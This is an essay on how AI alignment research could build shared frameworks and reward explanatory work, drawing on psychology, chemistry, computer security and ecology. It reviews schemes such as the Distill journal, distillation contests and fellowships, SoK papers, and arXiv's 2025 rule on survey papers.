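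Definitions alone do not give a field shared methods, because scientists learn words such as "element" partly from examples. A glossary would therefore probably help rival schools less than worked cases showing how each school would describe the same experiment.

It is harder for a field to do without agreement on what counts as success. Researchers with different ideals of alignment can understand a method for reducing a model's false statements and still disagree about whether it is progress. Many alignment researchers also worry about systems more capable than any that exist, and they disagree about how much experiments on current models reveal about those systems. One researcher may think a problem is solved while another thinks the solution is still untested. More results of the same kind will not settle that disagreement. It might help if each side stated what it expects to happen as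 models become more capable.

### Shimi's shared framework

Adam Shimi wants alignment researchers to share a framework without adopting a single paradigm. He points out that readers of a complexity theory paper can tell how it fits into the field without knowing who wrote it, because most such papers contain one of a few standard types of result. Readers of an alignment post often have to guess how it fits from the author's name and some keywords.

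Shimi sees two ways to build a single paradigm and rejects both. The first is to base it on a theory of a fundamental concept, such as agency. But paradigms take decades or centuries to develop, and a field's first one usually cannot answer the questions later researchers consider fundamental. The second is to fix a definition of the problem, but researchers do not yet know enough to choose one.

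He starts instead from the deliberately vague aim of making AIs well-behaved, and divides research into three categories:

- studying what "AIs" means, in other words what kinds of systems people will build;
- studying what "well-behaved" means;
- trying to solve the problem, given some answer to the other two questions.

Several paradigms can coexist within this framework. Shimi asks people who propose solutions to state their assumptions about the first two questions, because they always make some. For example, the problem of inner alignment arises only if AIs are models optimised by some training process. A reader who expects a different kind of AI can then see that the disagreement is about the problem, not the solution.

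One commenter found the proposal too abstract and asked what anyone should do differently. Another doubted that people were pushing for a single paradigm, and worried that posts would fill with boilerplate and become harder to read if all authors restated their assumptions. Shimi admits that some research, including Wentworth's work on abstraction, does not fit neatly into any category. He planned to test the framework by using it to review posts, but the reviewers would have had to judge for themselves whether it helped.

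Chemistry shows that partial agreement can be enough. In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists shared rules about the proportions in which elements combine but disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist. Kuhn wrote that how much a community needs to agree on depends on what it does.

### Groundwork in psychology

Psychologists have had a similar argument for decades. In *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, Eronen and Bringmann (2021) recall Paul Meehl's complaint from 1978 that theories in psychology come and go with little cumulative progress, and think it is still true. They say good theories are hard to develop because psychologists have few robust phenomena to explain, often cannot be sure that a test measures the intended concept, and struggle to establish causes. Better experiments could help with the first and third problems, but the second exists partly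 because the concepts have not been clarified.

*Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attempt to improve psychology's results exposed gaps in its concepts. After many published findings failed to replicate, reformers encouraged psychologists to state their predictions and analyses in advance. Even highly motivated researchers often could not do this precisely. When they had to specify how large an effect to expect, they mostly used a conventional "medium" size or their software's default. When replications failed, the two sides struggled to agree on what the original theory said, even if they tried seriously to settle their differences, so the results could not end the dispute.

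Scheel and colleagues want psychologists to do more groundwork before testing a hypothesis. This includes defining their concepts, developing valid measures, specifying what causes what, and stating when the theory applies and what else the test assumes. Social psychologists, for example, borrowed the word "priming" from cognitive psychology, where the effects lasted seconds, and used it for effects that supposedly lasted months. "Grit" correlates so highly with conscientiousness that it may be the same trait under another name. Scheel and colleagues think the field should reward this groundwork as "a crucial goal in itself".

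An invented example shows how groundwork can make a test more informative. Suppose a theory has an even chance of being true and predicts that people who feel excluded become more sensitive to pain. The test also relies on four assumptions: that the procedure makes people feel excluded, that it does not affect pain in some other way, that participants follow the instructions, and that the pain measure works. Let *q* be the chance that all four hold, independently of whether the theory is true, and suppose the effect appears only if they all hold and the theory is true. If no effect appears, the chance that the theory is true falls from 1/2 to

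(1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*)

If each assumption has an independent 80% chance of holding, *q* is about 0.41, and the theory has a 37% chance of being true after failing the test. If groundwork raises each assumption's chance to 95%, *q* is about 0.81, and the theory's chance of being true after failing drops to 16%.

Oberauer and Lewandowsky, in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, argue that findings fail to replicate partly because the logical links between theories and tests are weak. *Poor hypotheses and research waste in biology* warns that biologists, too, form hypotheses before they fully understand the theories behind them.

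There is little direct evidence that such clarification has improved later studies. The closest evidence comes from two 2020 studies of common measures in social and personality psychology, by Hussey and Hughes and by Shaw and colleagues. Measures with less published evidence of validity were less likely to do well when researchers evaluated them on new data. But people who validate their measures may also design better ones. *There Is No Theory Crisis in Psychological Science* argues that psychology is so complex that its theories will always fall short of traditional scientific standards, and that recent proposals for improving them are not very feasible.

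### Thousands of constructs and scales

Psychologists have measured how fragmented their field is. They call concepts such as self-esteem "constructs", and the questionnaires and other tests they use to assess them "measures". In *A Fragmented Field* (2025), Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues combined two large databases covering 30 years of research. They found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures every year, use most measures very few times, and show no sign of converging on common ones. In the psychology of work, the number of constructs has more than doubled since 2013. *Read my lips* (2026) questions whether researchers in that branch have been too eager to accept redundant constructs.

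*Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023) reports that psychologists use most measures only once or twice. A test's name is also an unreliable guide to what it measures. One database contains 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire", 15 called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale". Researchers who combine studies by test name may therefore be combining measurements of different things.

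Elson and colleagues track fragmentation with a quantity called normalised Shannon entropy. In its usual form, with *n* measures and *p*ᵢ as the share of all uses that go to measure *i*, it is

−(Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ) / ln *n*

The fragmentation score is 100% if 100 studies use four scales 25 times each, and about 12% if 97 of them use one scale and the other three scales appear once each. One analysis found that psychology's fragmentation stayed fairly steady over time, while Anvari and colleagues found that it was increasing.

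The few widely used tests come almost entirely from clinical psychology. Of the seven with more than 10,000 recorded uses, six measure symptoms of depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. This may be because hospitals and drug trials need comparable scores. If so, practical users can give a field common measures even when researchers have not agreed on a theory or explained the rival ones especially well.

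Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024), in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, defend having many measures. A questionnaire may need new wording for another language, culture or age group, and one label can cover several theories. Researchers disagree about what psychopathy is, for example, so they need several tests to cover all the views. There are very many tests of general mental ability, and their results agree, which is good evidence that they measure something real. Psychologists would lack that evidence if everyone had used one test. *Questioning Psychological Constructs* (2023) also objects to the trend towards sharper definitions, arguing that psychological phenomena are themselves complex and variable.

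Both sides have a point, because counting measures does not distinguish useful variety from duplication. A new psychopathy test based on a different theory gives researchers something to compare, but a fifteenth job satisfaction scale may only make it harder to combine results. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the tests, which is distillation work.

### The risk of settling too early

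A field could reward synthesis too soon. A popular synthesis can fix a vocabulary before anyone knows whether it suits the subject. It can hide disagreements, as some influential reviews have done. It can also direct newcomers to one agenda, especially if there are few other introductions.

Even a well-earned consensus can lead a field to drop good questions. Before Lavoisier, chemists explained why metals are so alike by saying that they all contained a substance called phlogiston. When chemists adopted Lavoisier's theory, they gave up this explanation and were discouraged from asking the question, and they took up such questions again only in the twentieth century. Most physicists also stopped looking for the cause of gravity after Newton, until Einstein explained it. Both theories helped researchers a great deal in other ways. A synthesis that researchers adopt because it is clear, or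 because nobody has written another, could lead them to drop as many questions and help them less.

But researchers in a field without a synthesis still make assumptions. Newcomers pick up these assumptions from their teachers and may not learn that anyone disagrees. The psychologists who planned their studies around a "medium" effect used a convention to set the effect size their theories predicted. When an assumption is written down, critics at least have something definite to attack. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's view that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." Physicists no longer think electricity is a special fluid, but that definite belief led to the Leyden jar.

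This reply is weaker in an unsettled field, where errors in a synthesis are harder to catch. In such a field, it still seems safer to reward work that compares rival views than work that combines them.

### Setting rival views side by side

The early theories of electricity show what such a comparison can reveal. Kuhn describes three groups:

| What the group treated as basic | What it had trouble with |
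|---|---|
| Attraction, and producing electricity by rubbing | Repulsion, which it tended to explain as a mechanical rebound, and conduction, which it put off studying |
| Attraction and repulsion equally | All but the simplest conduction effects |
| Conduction of a fluid | Several kinds of attraction and repulsion |

A reader of this table in 1740 could have seen that no group could explain attraction, repulsion and conduction together, and that a theory that explained all three should impress every group. Franklin's theory came close to explaining them all. The table meets both Wentworth's request and Kwa's, since it explains each group's frame and identifies a problem that all the groups should want to solve. But it was made with hindsight, and electricians at the time might have disputed which effects belonged in it.

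Comparison can also show that a dispute doesn't matter. In 1759, Robert Symmer proposed that electricity consisted of two fluids instead of one. Electricians soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two theories. They remained divided for many years, but both groups continued to make progress with the methods they shared.

Other formats suit other disagreements. Before an experiment, rivals can write down together what each expects and which result would change their minds. Alignment researchers have published long conversations between people who disagree, though a newcomer may have to search the comments for the best arguments. Elson and colleagues propose an open repository of psychological tests, with their scoring rules and typical scores. Iliescu and colleagues support the idea, although they oppose forced standardisation. Researchers could use the repository to see which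 tests overlap, and would still be free to choose among them.

Comparisons may also be easier to judge than other conceptual work. Reviewers can ask members of each school whether a comparison describes their view fairly, without having to agree on which school is right. A bland comparison could pass that test, so reviewers should also check whether it identifies at least one observation whose outcome the schools would predict differently.

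## Attempts to reward distillation and how they turned out

A field that wants more such comparisons has to give people a reason to write them. Since about 2010, researchers and funders have tried publication credit, prizes, training and wages. People who want to explain research may lack recognition, time or skill, and funders may struggle to select good explainers. Most schemes dealt with one or two of these obstacles and then ran into another.

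### A journal for explanations

The journal *Distill*, which published articles on machine learning from 2016 to 2021, tried to get explanatory work ordinary academic credit. Chris Olah, one of its founders, had already succeeded without such credit. People had read his blog articles more than two million times, and universities used some of them in courses. But when he gave up most of his blogging for the journal, Olah (2017) admitted feeling that explaining other people's discoveries was less important than research, and that his work often seemed illegitimate to him. He had met others with the same worry. He wrote that excellent explainers could get very good jobs, but outsiders couldn't see how, so planning a career around explanation was a big gamble.

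The founders of *Distill* thought that universities and employers would take explanations seriously if a journal published them, and that more people would then write them. *Distill* therefore had peer review and a registration number, and Google Scholar listed its articles. Its guidelines ruled out work substantially similar to something published elsewhere, partly so that nobody would mistake an article for the blog post that accompanies a real paper. The journal also gave collaborators a neutral place to publish, since the owner of a personal blog tends to get most of the credit for what appears there.

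Reviewers asked whether an article advanced discussion among researchers, communicated outstandingly well and was honest about its weaknesses. An article could meet the first requirement by offering a new perspective on known results.

According to the guidelines, a good article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate. Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, advised authors to expect both the article and its review to take about twice as long as for a conference paper. For his own article, he reread a textbook, watched a lecture course and threw away his whole draft a couple of times. He still recommended the experience and thought it made him a better researcher.

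The editors, all volunteers with other jobs, worked hard as well. Few researchers can both explain a subject and design interactive diagrams, so the editors taught authors the missing skills. *Distill Update 2018* put this help at up to 20–80 hours per article.

By August 2018 *Distill* had published 12 papers and had over a million readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations each, which would have put it in the top 2% of indexed journals. The editors called this comparison somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes very little can more easily choose only papers with a big impact. The average also mixes explanations with new research. Of the three papers listed in ML Anthology's *Distill 2018*, two presented new ways of visualising what networks do, and one mainly surveyed existing methods. The journal later published the articles on "circuits" inside image models that helped found mechanistic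 interpretability. *Distill* clearly helped some research get noticed, but its citation record is weak evidence of how pure exposition fared.

The articles probably saved readers more time than they took to produce. Suppose one took its authors 100 hours and its editors 50, had 20,000 readers, and had a 50% chance of staying relevant. By the break-even rule, it would only have to save each reader about a minute.

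### Why the editors stopped

The editors suspended *Distill* in July 2021 and later made the suspension indefinite. They explained in *Distill Hiatus* (2021) that they no longer believed their original theory, because publishing in a journal like *Distill* did not seem to change how seriously most institutions took unconventional work. More liberal institutions would respect a high-quality article wherever it appeared, and conservative ones remained unconvinced. The editors also did not think the lack of a venue was the main obstacle for authors. They saw a bigger problem in the effort each article took and the rare mix of scientific and design skills it required.

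This is the judgment of a few insiders, who did not survey hiring committees. The experiment was also small, so many committees probably never considered a candidate with a *Distill* article and had little reason to change their rules. The journal's history is therefore weak evidence that recognition does not matter, but better evidence that a journal cannot produce many explanations by offering recognition alone.

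The editors' roles as mentors and judges also conflicted. They would help an author for weeks and then have to accept or reject the article, which was hard on both the editor and the author. Their help often amounted to a co-author's share of the work, and some authors offered them co-authorship. That would have been a fair reward, but an editor who took it could no longer judge the article independently. *Distill* dropped mentoring from its official policy in 2018, but three years later each article still needed significant work from an editor.

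A related difficulty was that few people could do this kind of work. The best editors were often the best authors, so critics accused the journal of promoting its own staff. To avoid that appearance, the journal held back several of its editors' articles, even though it believed readers would have valued them. Several volunteers also burned out.

Paying the editors might have kept the journal going longer, but they would still have had to both help authors and reject them. The editors recommended self-publication, on a separate website for each article if necessary. Anthropic's interpretability team, which Olah leads, is their best-known successor. It published *Toy Models of Superposition* on its own site in much the same style, and the company paid the authors' salaries.

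That route is open only to people whose employer wants explanations. In *Distilling Research at Scale*, Oderinwale (2025) found no shared venue that had replaced the journal. She notes that each article needed a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualisation expert. To reduce this work, she proposes a collection of interactive diagrams that any author could embed in a paper, much as programmers reuse code. But somebody would have to build the first few hundred, and she acknowledges that academics are often too busy for work that does not advance their careers.

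### A prize with 59 entries

The Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning began in 2017 with $125,000 from Olah, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, enough for twelve prizes of $10,000. On its page about the prize, Distill promised awards every year from 2018, with decisions by the end of February. The prize was legally separate from the journal, and work published anywhere could win.

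Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* explains why the foundation gave $25,000 and agreed to run the prize. The foundation hoped to encourage researchers to understand their systems deeply, and to meet people who could think and write clearly about them. It estimated that without its grant the prize had a 60% chance of going ahead equally well, a 30% chance of being run less well and a 10% chance of not happening.

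The difficulty turned out to be judging the entries, not money. By August 2018 the organisers had 59 submissions and had chosen no winner. Some entries were lecture series many hours long, which the organisers had not expected and had no good way of assessing. They also blamed the delay on their own perfectionism, and set a new target of Thanksgiving 2018. In September 2026 the page on the prize still named no winners, and it seems that the prize was never awarded.

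Even a well-run prize would have been a poor way to pay for the work. If three of the 59 entrants had won $10,000 each, the average entrant would have received about $500. For 100 hours of work, that is $5 an hour, paid only after the work is finished. Prizes therefore suit people who already have another source of income. One LessWrong reader wrote of an earlier prize for AI alignment research that, as far as he could tell, all 16 awards went to people who worked on alignment full time or had financial support that let them concentrate on it.

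### Wentworth's call

Alignment researchers took up the problem in April 2022, when Wentworth complained in *Call For Distillers* that many of his colleagues wrote up their ideas badly. Even good writers lost time to writing explanations. Wentworth had recently spent about two months turning rough mathematics into a post, most of it working on the explanation, and still did not think he had explained it very well.

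Wentworth described two possible jobs. An independent distiller chooses published work, finds new examples, works out the intuitive story behind the mathematics and explains what the work is for. His example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking. This saves the researchers time, and a good example may also help with the research itself. His example was Mark Xu, who had written up ideas of Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, though Wentworth believed Xu was doing this on the way to becoming a researcher.

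Wentworth thought it was easy to start as an independent distiller, because a beginner could distil a few papers and show the results to a funder. One of the two funders he suggested, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed seven months later along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. An occupation that depends on two or three grantmakers is still risky, even if outsiders can now see how to enter it.

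Some readers doubted that distillation was a separate occupation. One pointed out that original researchers also read something, get confused and resolve the confusion, but may not write down how they did it. People who set out to teach an idea sometimes discover that it is wrong, which is original research. A scheme that pays only for faithful explanation might therefore discourage explainers from finding errors, which is the most useful thing they can do.

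Wentworth's post became popular, and contests, courses and many amateur distillations followed. In a later review, a LessWrong user was unsure how much of this the post had caused, since the community already seemed ready for such a wave. The reviewer thought some of the results were great, but wrote that "many of the results have felt kinda meh to me" and that the word "distillation" in a title had become slightly off-putting. Beginners had distilled papers to learn, which was reasonable for each of them but made the good explanations harder to find. The reviewer also noticed that Wentworth had asked for people who would invest in the skill of distilling, but the community had mostly responded by producing distillations.

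### A contest for students

Within three weeks of Wentworth's post, EA Berkeley, an effective altruism group at the University of California, announced a contest for students. Entrants had to explain a difficult piece of alignment research, preferably one from a list. The organiser received 48 entries from 26 universities and gave out 17 prizes: one of $2,500, one of $1,250, six of $500 and nine of $250. The prizes totalled $9,000, or about $190 per entry.

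Each entry went to two of the five judges, all of whom worked in alignment. They scored it for depth of understanding, clarity, length, originality and accessibility, and could add points for other merits. The organiser divided each score by that judge's average so that a harsh judge would not put an entry at a disadvantage.

Nineteen of the 48 entries scored above the average score given by each of their two judges. If the judges had scored at random, about 12 entries would have done so if half of all scores were above average, and about 17 if 60% were. So the judges probably agreed to some extent, but these figures don't show strong agreement. Before the contest, one reader had raised another concern, that a distillation could seem good but contain subtle mistakes that only an expert would catch. Expert judges help with this if they know the particular paper.

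The winner, Adam Khoja of Berkeley, had explained one of Wentworth's research programmes. When the organiser asked Wentworth for feedback, the conclusion was that Khoja was about ready for SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The organiser counted this as a success, and was also pleased that a couple of students new to the Berkeley group had since joined its summer reading groups or come to its social events. She estimated that she and others had spent 130–150 hours on the contest, which she thought worthwhile if it brought a few more people into the field.

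By that standard the contest may have been a bargain. But although it rewarded distillation, it mostly selected future researchers. At least one winner was a committed explainer. Callum McDougall, who won $500, soon helped to run a distillation course. He later wrote much of the teaching material for ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for alignment work, though he might well have done both without the prize.

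Another contest in early 2022 paid its winners much more. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the center assessed 30 proposals for getting an AI system to report what it knows and gave eight people a total of $70,000. The winners received an average of $8,750 each, compared with about $530 in the distillation contest. The gap fits the complaint that new ideas pay better than explanations, but the two contests had different funders, and only the distillation contest was restricted to students.

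### Teaching people to distil

The course that McDougall helped to lead tried to teach people to write distillations instead of paying them to. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) describes a six-week trial for three to five groups, each with three or four participants and a facilitator. In the first two weeks, participants would work out what makes a distillation useful and study how successful researchers write. They would spend the third week learning to understand difficult material, and the next two writing a distillation and getting comments on it. In the last week, they would decide whether their ideas about good explanation still seemed right.

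The organisers said they were not sure what made a distillation great, so they planned discussions rather than lectures. One applicant thought the start was too theoretical and suggested that everyone write a short piece in the first week, get feedback and revise it. That seems sensible, since two weeks is a long time to spend on theory.

No published evaluation of the trial seems to exist. A good evaluation would have given new readers distillations that the same people wrote before and after the course, then tested how well the readers understood each subject.

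### Encouragement, money, mentors and science

In May 2022 a LessWrong writer questioned whether calls, contests and courses could produce much good exposition. The post compared four strategies, each of which depends on a different belief about why there is so little of it:

| Strategy | When it would work best |
|---|---|
| Encourage people | many could explain well but have not thought of trying |
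| Pay them | they could explain well but cannot afford the time |
| Mentor them | a few experts have the skill and can pass it on |
| Study exposition as a science | hardly anyone knows how to do it reliably |

The writer held the last of these beliefs, arguing that exposition depends heavily on taste and that even people who sometimes explain things very well can't do so every time. Bright school students write terrible proofs, but they can learn to write good ones in a university course. They also write terrible explanations, and no similar course exists to teach them to write good ones. If the writer is right, encouragement and money will mainly produce more mediocre explanations. Mentorship would help a few people, but it does not scale well, and what the mentors know stays within a small circle.

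The writer therefore wanted people to find out what makes explanations work and to describe reusable techniques. The follow-up, *Exposition as science*, is a self-described disorganised list of some examples of progress and ideas for more.

Wentworth broadly agreed. He said his call had been worth writing because it took him little effort, but he did not think it had addressed the main obstacle to getting more good distillations. Another researcher in the discussion said more bluntly that most distillations he had seen on the site, including many of his own, had taught their authors something but were useless to nearly everyone else.

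But Wentworth still thought that paying people who are great at exposition is a good use of funds, even if there are very few of them, as long as funders can identify them. He expected this to be unusually easy, because an explanation is visible and even readers with little expertise should be able to tell whether they understand it. The main danger is that readers wrongly think they have understood, and he suggested that they guard against this by trying to use what they think they have learned.

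Suppose 100 readers study explanation A and another 100 study explanation B. Readers rate A nine out of ten on average and B seven. Then everyone tries the same new problem, and 40 of A's readers solve it, compared with 70 of B's. A funder who relied on ratings would hire the wrong author. None of the alignment contests or fellowships described here seems to have tested readers this way, although a test with a few dozen volunteers would cost much less than a fellowship.

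Wentworth's optimism is most justified for mathematical work, where readers can test their understanding by trying to prove or calculate something. Understanding of a contested concept is harder to test. An explanation of "deceptive alignment" may leave readers confident and able to use the term consistently, while another school of researchers thinks they have learned the wrong thing. Each school could still check whether readers can predict what its members would say about a new case, which is similar to Kuhn's standard for a successful translation.

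### Paying people to explain

A salary or stipend gives an explainer time, and several alignment groups have offered one. The most demanding job came from Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, shortly before Wentworth's call. Demski wanted someone to explain infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions when none of the hypotheses it considers describes the world exactly. He thought the theory was very promising, but several people had given up on reading the existing posts. He had studied the first three repeatedly and still wasn't fluent enough to use the ideas confidently in his own work.

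The successful applicant would need to understand all the mathematics, including topology and functional analysis, and be a good editor and judge of exposition. They would write accessible introductions and help with a textbook and exercises. In the comments, one reader asked why Demski did not offer a bounty, as the Alignment Research Center had. Another answered that he would not take on such a long and difficult project for the chance of a subjectively judged prize. He suggested bounties for tasks of a week or two, followed by a job for whoever did them well, which would make selection cheap and still pay for the long work.

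According to a later comment, someone got the job and produced explanations. But the explainer had to learn almost as much about the subject as a researcher, and a person who can do that can usually do research instead, often for more credit.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) employs people in something closer to Wentworth's adjunct role. A recruitment post for its communications team describes a typical week in which a staff writer helped the institute's technical governance researchers cut a document to 66% of its length and, by the team's own estimate, make it 20% better. Other employers want explanations for the public. *Rational Animations is looking for an AI Safety scriptwriter* offered $50–150 an hour for scripts, though anyone on the top rate would at first get no more than ten hours a week. The channel had only one active writer on AI safety at the time.

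### Fellowships at AISafety.info

AISafety.info, an online collection of questions and answers about AI risk that Rob Miles started, ran the fellowships with the clearest output. *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* (2023) offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. Applicants first had to write or improve answers as volunteers and comment on one another's work, so the organisers could choose fellows based on what they had done.

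For the second round, from July to October 2023, the organisers added a three-day writing event. *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon* offered $1,000, $600, $300 and $100 for the best four entries, and $200 for a serious entry picked at random. The main purpose was again to select fellows, and applicants would also name the people they most wanted to work with. Such an event is a more reliable test than a polished sample, because it shows how applicants write to a deadline and whether they help others.

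After the two rounds, *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* reported 280 published answers and hundreds of drafts. If each round had five full-time fellows, the fellows received $75,000 in total, or about $270 per published answer. The actual cost per answer could be higher or lower, because volunteers wrote some of the material and the fellows also worked on the drafts. By one organiser's count, about 20,000 people a month were visiting the site around then, before any serious effort to publicise it. *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a Manifund request for further funding, describes a plan to follow the soft launch with a video for Miles's large YouTube audience. These figures don't show how many visitors understood the answers or did anything different afterwards.

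In 2025 the magazine Asterisk tried a lighter scheme, the *AI Blogging Fellowship*, which offered a $1,000 stipend, weekly discussions of drafts and access to experienced writers such as Scott Alexander. Asterisk also republished the fellows' posts on its site to help them find readers. The stipend was too small to live on, and Asterisk's announcement presented the fellowship partly as an excuse to sit down and write, so it was aimed at people who already had the time and needed readers and practice.

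Researchers who receive funding may still not explain their own work. In *Understanding Trust project update*, which covers what he did with his funding in 2025, Demski says he recorded most of his project's meetings so that he could publish videos explaining the research, but admits he was bad at this part of the project. The research continued, and two of his mentees co-authored a paper. A researcher with money for both research and explanation will probably do the one they are better at, which is an argument for paying an adjunct distiller separately.

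### Systematization papers in computer security

Computer security has a cheaper and more durable arrangement. Since 2010, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference in the field, has invited papers that systematise existing knowledge. Authors mark them with the prefix "SoK", for "systematization of knowledge". The conference's regular committee holds them to the same standard as other papers, but judges them on their treatment of existing work and their value to the community, and does not require new results.

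The reward is an ordinary paper at a prestigious conference, which every employer in the field values. The symposium already had institutions' respect and extended it to another kind of work, while *Distill* had to persuade them to respect a new journal. The symposium also created a separate category for this work and told reviewers what to look for. The theoretical computer scientists who complained about their own conferences in 2008 wanted a change of attitude, which is harder to put into practice.

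The symposium does not want plain surveys, and the committee may reject them without a full review. A suitable paper gives a new viewpoint on a major area, supports or challenges a long-held belief with strong evidence, or offers a convincing classification of the area. For example, *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013), by László Szekeres and colleagues, breaks attacks that exploit memory errors in programs into a sequence of steps and shows which step each known defence blocks. It then compares the defences by how much they protect, how much they slow a program down and whether they work with existing software. This comparison helps explain why developers had not adopted most of them. Newcomers can use the paper to learn how the area fits together, and researchers can use it to look for gaps.

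Other conferences copied the systematization of knowledge (SoK) format, including SaTML, a conference on the security and trustworthiness of machine learning, which is good evidence of demand. We would need separate acceptance rates for SoK and ordinary papers to tell whether committees treat the two equally. The format doesn't fund the time to write, so it works best for people with a research salary. Because an author must add a viewpoint or a classification, it rewards synthesis and clarification but does little for someone who explains a single difficult theory faithfully.

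### Blog posts and position papers

In 2022 the machine learning conference ICLR introduced a track for blog posts about previously published research. The conference asked authors to declare any connection with the people whose work they discussed, and asked reviewers to check that posts were critical and objective enough. These rules favoured careful explanation of other people's work, which hardly any prestigious venue had rewarded.

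*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a post from the first year by Shengyi Huang and colleagues, shows what such a track can produce. Proximal policy optimization is a popular method for training systems by trial and error. Its published description leaves out many small programming choices that affect how well it works. Huang and his colleagues found these choices, explained them and supplied code, so that readers could reproduce the method's results without rediscovering each choice. A standard conference committee would probably have questioned the post's novelty.

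ICML, another leading conference, added a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. These papers argue for a view about the field and don't have to present a new method or experiment. According to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025), ICML gave separate awards for outstanding position papers, research papers, and older papers that had stood the test of time, so position papers didn't have to compete with new theorems for a prize.

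The position paper track gives researchers a recognised place to publish work that clarifies a term or exposes a hidden assumption. But it rewards advocacy, so a writer who sets out both sides of a dispute fairly may do worse than one who picks a side. Peer-reviewed tracks have become more useful since late 2025, when the preprint server arXiv began to require peer review for computer science surveys and position papers.

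### A centre that pays for synthesis

Ecologists have had an institution for synthesis since 1995, when the National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis (NCEAS) opened in Santa Barbara, California, with money from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers proposed questions they could answer by combining existing data and ideas, and scientific advisers chose the best proposals. The centre then paid for a group of perhaps a dozen people to meet several times, usually for a few days, and helped them with data, but it did not pay for new fieldwork. It also employed postdoctoral researchers who spent most of their time on synthesis.

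One of its groups dealt with a dispute about fish. In 2006 the marine ecologist Boris Worm and colleagues, another NCEAS group, projected that if existing trends continued, all the species people then fished would collapse by about 2048. Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist, strongly criticised the projection. One objection was that it relied on catches, which can fall because of new regulations or changes in demand even when fish are plentiful.

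Worm and Hilborn then jointly led a group at the centre that included scientists from both sides. The group combined catch records with scientific surveys and estimates of fish stocks. In 2009 it reported that fishing pressure had recently fallen in five of ten well-studied ecosystems, but that 63% of the assessed stocks worldwide still needed rebuilding. Each side could recognise part of its own view in these findings. The two camps had argued about which measurements counted, and the meetings gave them time to agree on a set. Fields with competing schools need this kind of synthesis most, and a single author would have struggled to make the result credible to both sides.

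Stephanie Hampton and John Parker (2011) found that the centre's groups published more papers when they met in person more often, and when they included a researcher based at the centre. Joining a group also seemed to help people's careers, because they collaborated more afterwards and became better known. However, groups that are going well may choose to meet more often, so the meetings may not fully explain the extra papers. The number of papers also doesn't show whether readers found the syntheses useful.

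The centre's weakness is its cost. The National Science Foundation's core funding ended in the early 2010s, and NCEAS has since relied on a mixture of other funders. The centre also benefits from having data that ecologists can combine. A similar group in AI alignment might have to spend its first meetings working out what its members disagree about. That would still be useful, and a few meetings of a dozen researchers would cost little compared with the budgets of the large AI companies. The money might have to come from a source that every school of thought trusts.

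### What each reward leaves undone

The arrangements that lasted longest either tied distillation to a form of credit that employers already accepted, as the SoK papers did, or paid people for their time, as NCEAS does. A fellowship could combine the two by funding several months of work that ends in an SoK paper. Selection seems to take the least effort when applicants first do a short piece of real work, as at AISafety.info. Nobody has convincingly solved the lack of skill in distillation. *Distill*'s editors could teach the skill, but only one article at a time, and the work was very hard on them.

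| Reward | Bottleneck it mainly addresses | Bottleneck it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The journal *Distill* | recognition, and skill through its editors' help | time, for both authors and editors |
| Distill Prize | recognition | selection, since the judges chose no winner |
| Wentworth's call | recognition | skill |
| Berkeley student contest | selection, mostly of future researchers | time for longer work |
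| Distillation practicum | skill | time, and proof that the training works |
| Infra-Bayesianism job | time | selection, because few people qualify |
| AISafety.info fellowships | time, and selection through trial work | recognition outside the alignment community |
| Asterisk fellowship | skill and recognition | time |
| SoK papers | recognition | time |
| Blog post and position paper tracks | recognition | time |
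| NCEAS working groups | time, and selection through proposals | recognition for explanation without a new synthesis |

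## What machine-written surveys and proofs do to the value of explanation

Most of these schemes began when a competent survey took weeks or months to write. Language models can now draft one in minutes, so a survey is less valuable as evidence about its author. But the models have also started to produce important new results, which makes explanation more valuable because there is far more to explain.

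AI tools can make a competent-looking survey weaker evidence that its author understands the subject. Suppose 100 researchers understand a subject well and another 100 do not. Without AI tools, 30 of the first group and 3 of the second can write a survey that looks competent, so a hiring committee that sees one can be 91% sure that its author understands the subject (30/33). If AI tools let 40 people in each group produce one, the figure falls to 50%, which is what the committee would have guessed without reading the survey.

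### arXiv's rule on surveys

On 31 October 2025 arXiv, the server where most computer scientists post papers before publication, announced that it would accept computer science review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying that language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers without new results. arXiv was receiving hundreds of computer science reviews a month, and thought most were little more than annotated bibliographies that did not seriously discuss open problems. It presented the change as stricter enforcement of its existing policies, which had never listed review articles or position papers as accepted types. Volunteer moderators had let good ones in at their discretion, but they no longer had time to judge them all.

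The rule puts synthesis at a disadvantage, because a good survey has to wait for referees while a weak experiment can still appear on the server within days.

This is hardest on authors early in their careers. A doctoral student without an invitation from a review journal has to find a willing venue and may wait months for a decision. Delay also does more damage in fast-moving fields. A survey of interpretability methods finished in late 2022 and delayed by nine months would have come out as researchers were moving to sparse dictionary learning. Authors can still post a survey on their own website or a forum, though fewer people in other fields will find it there.

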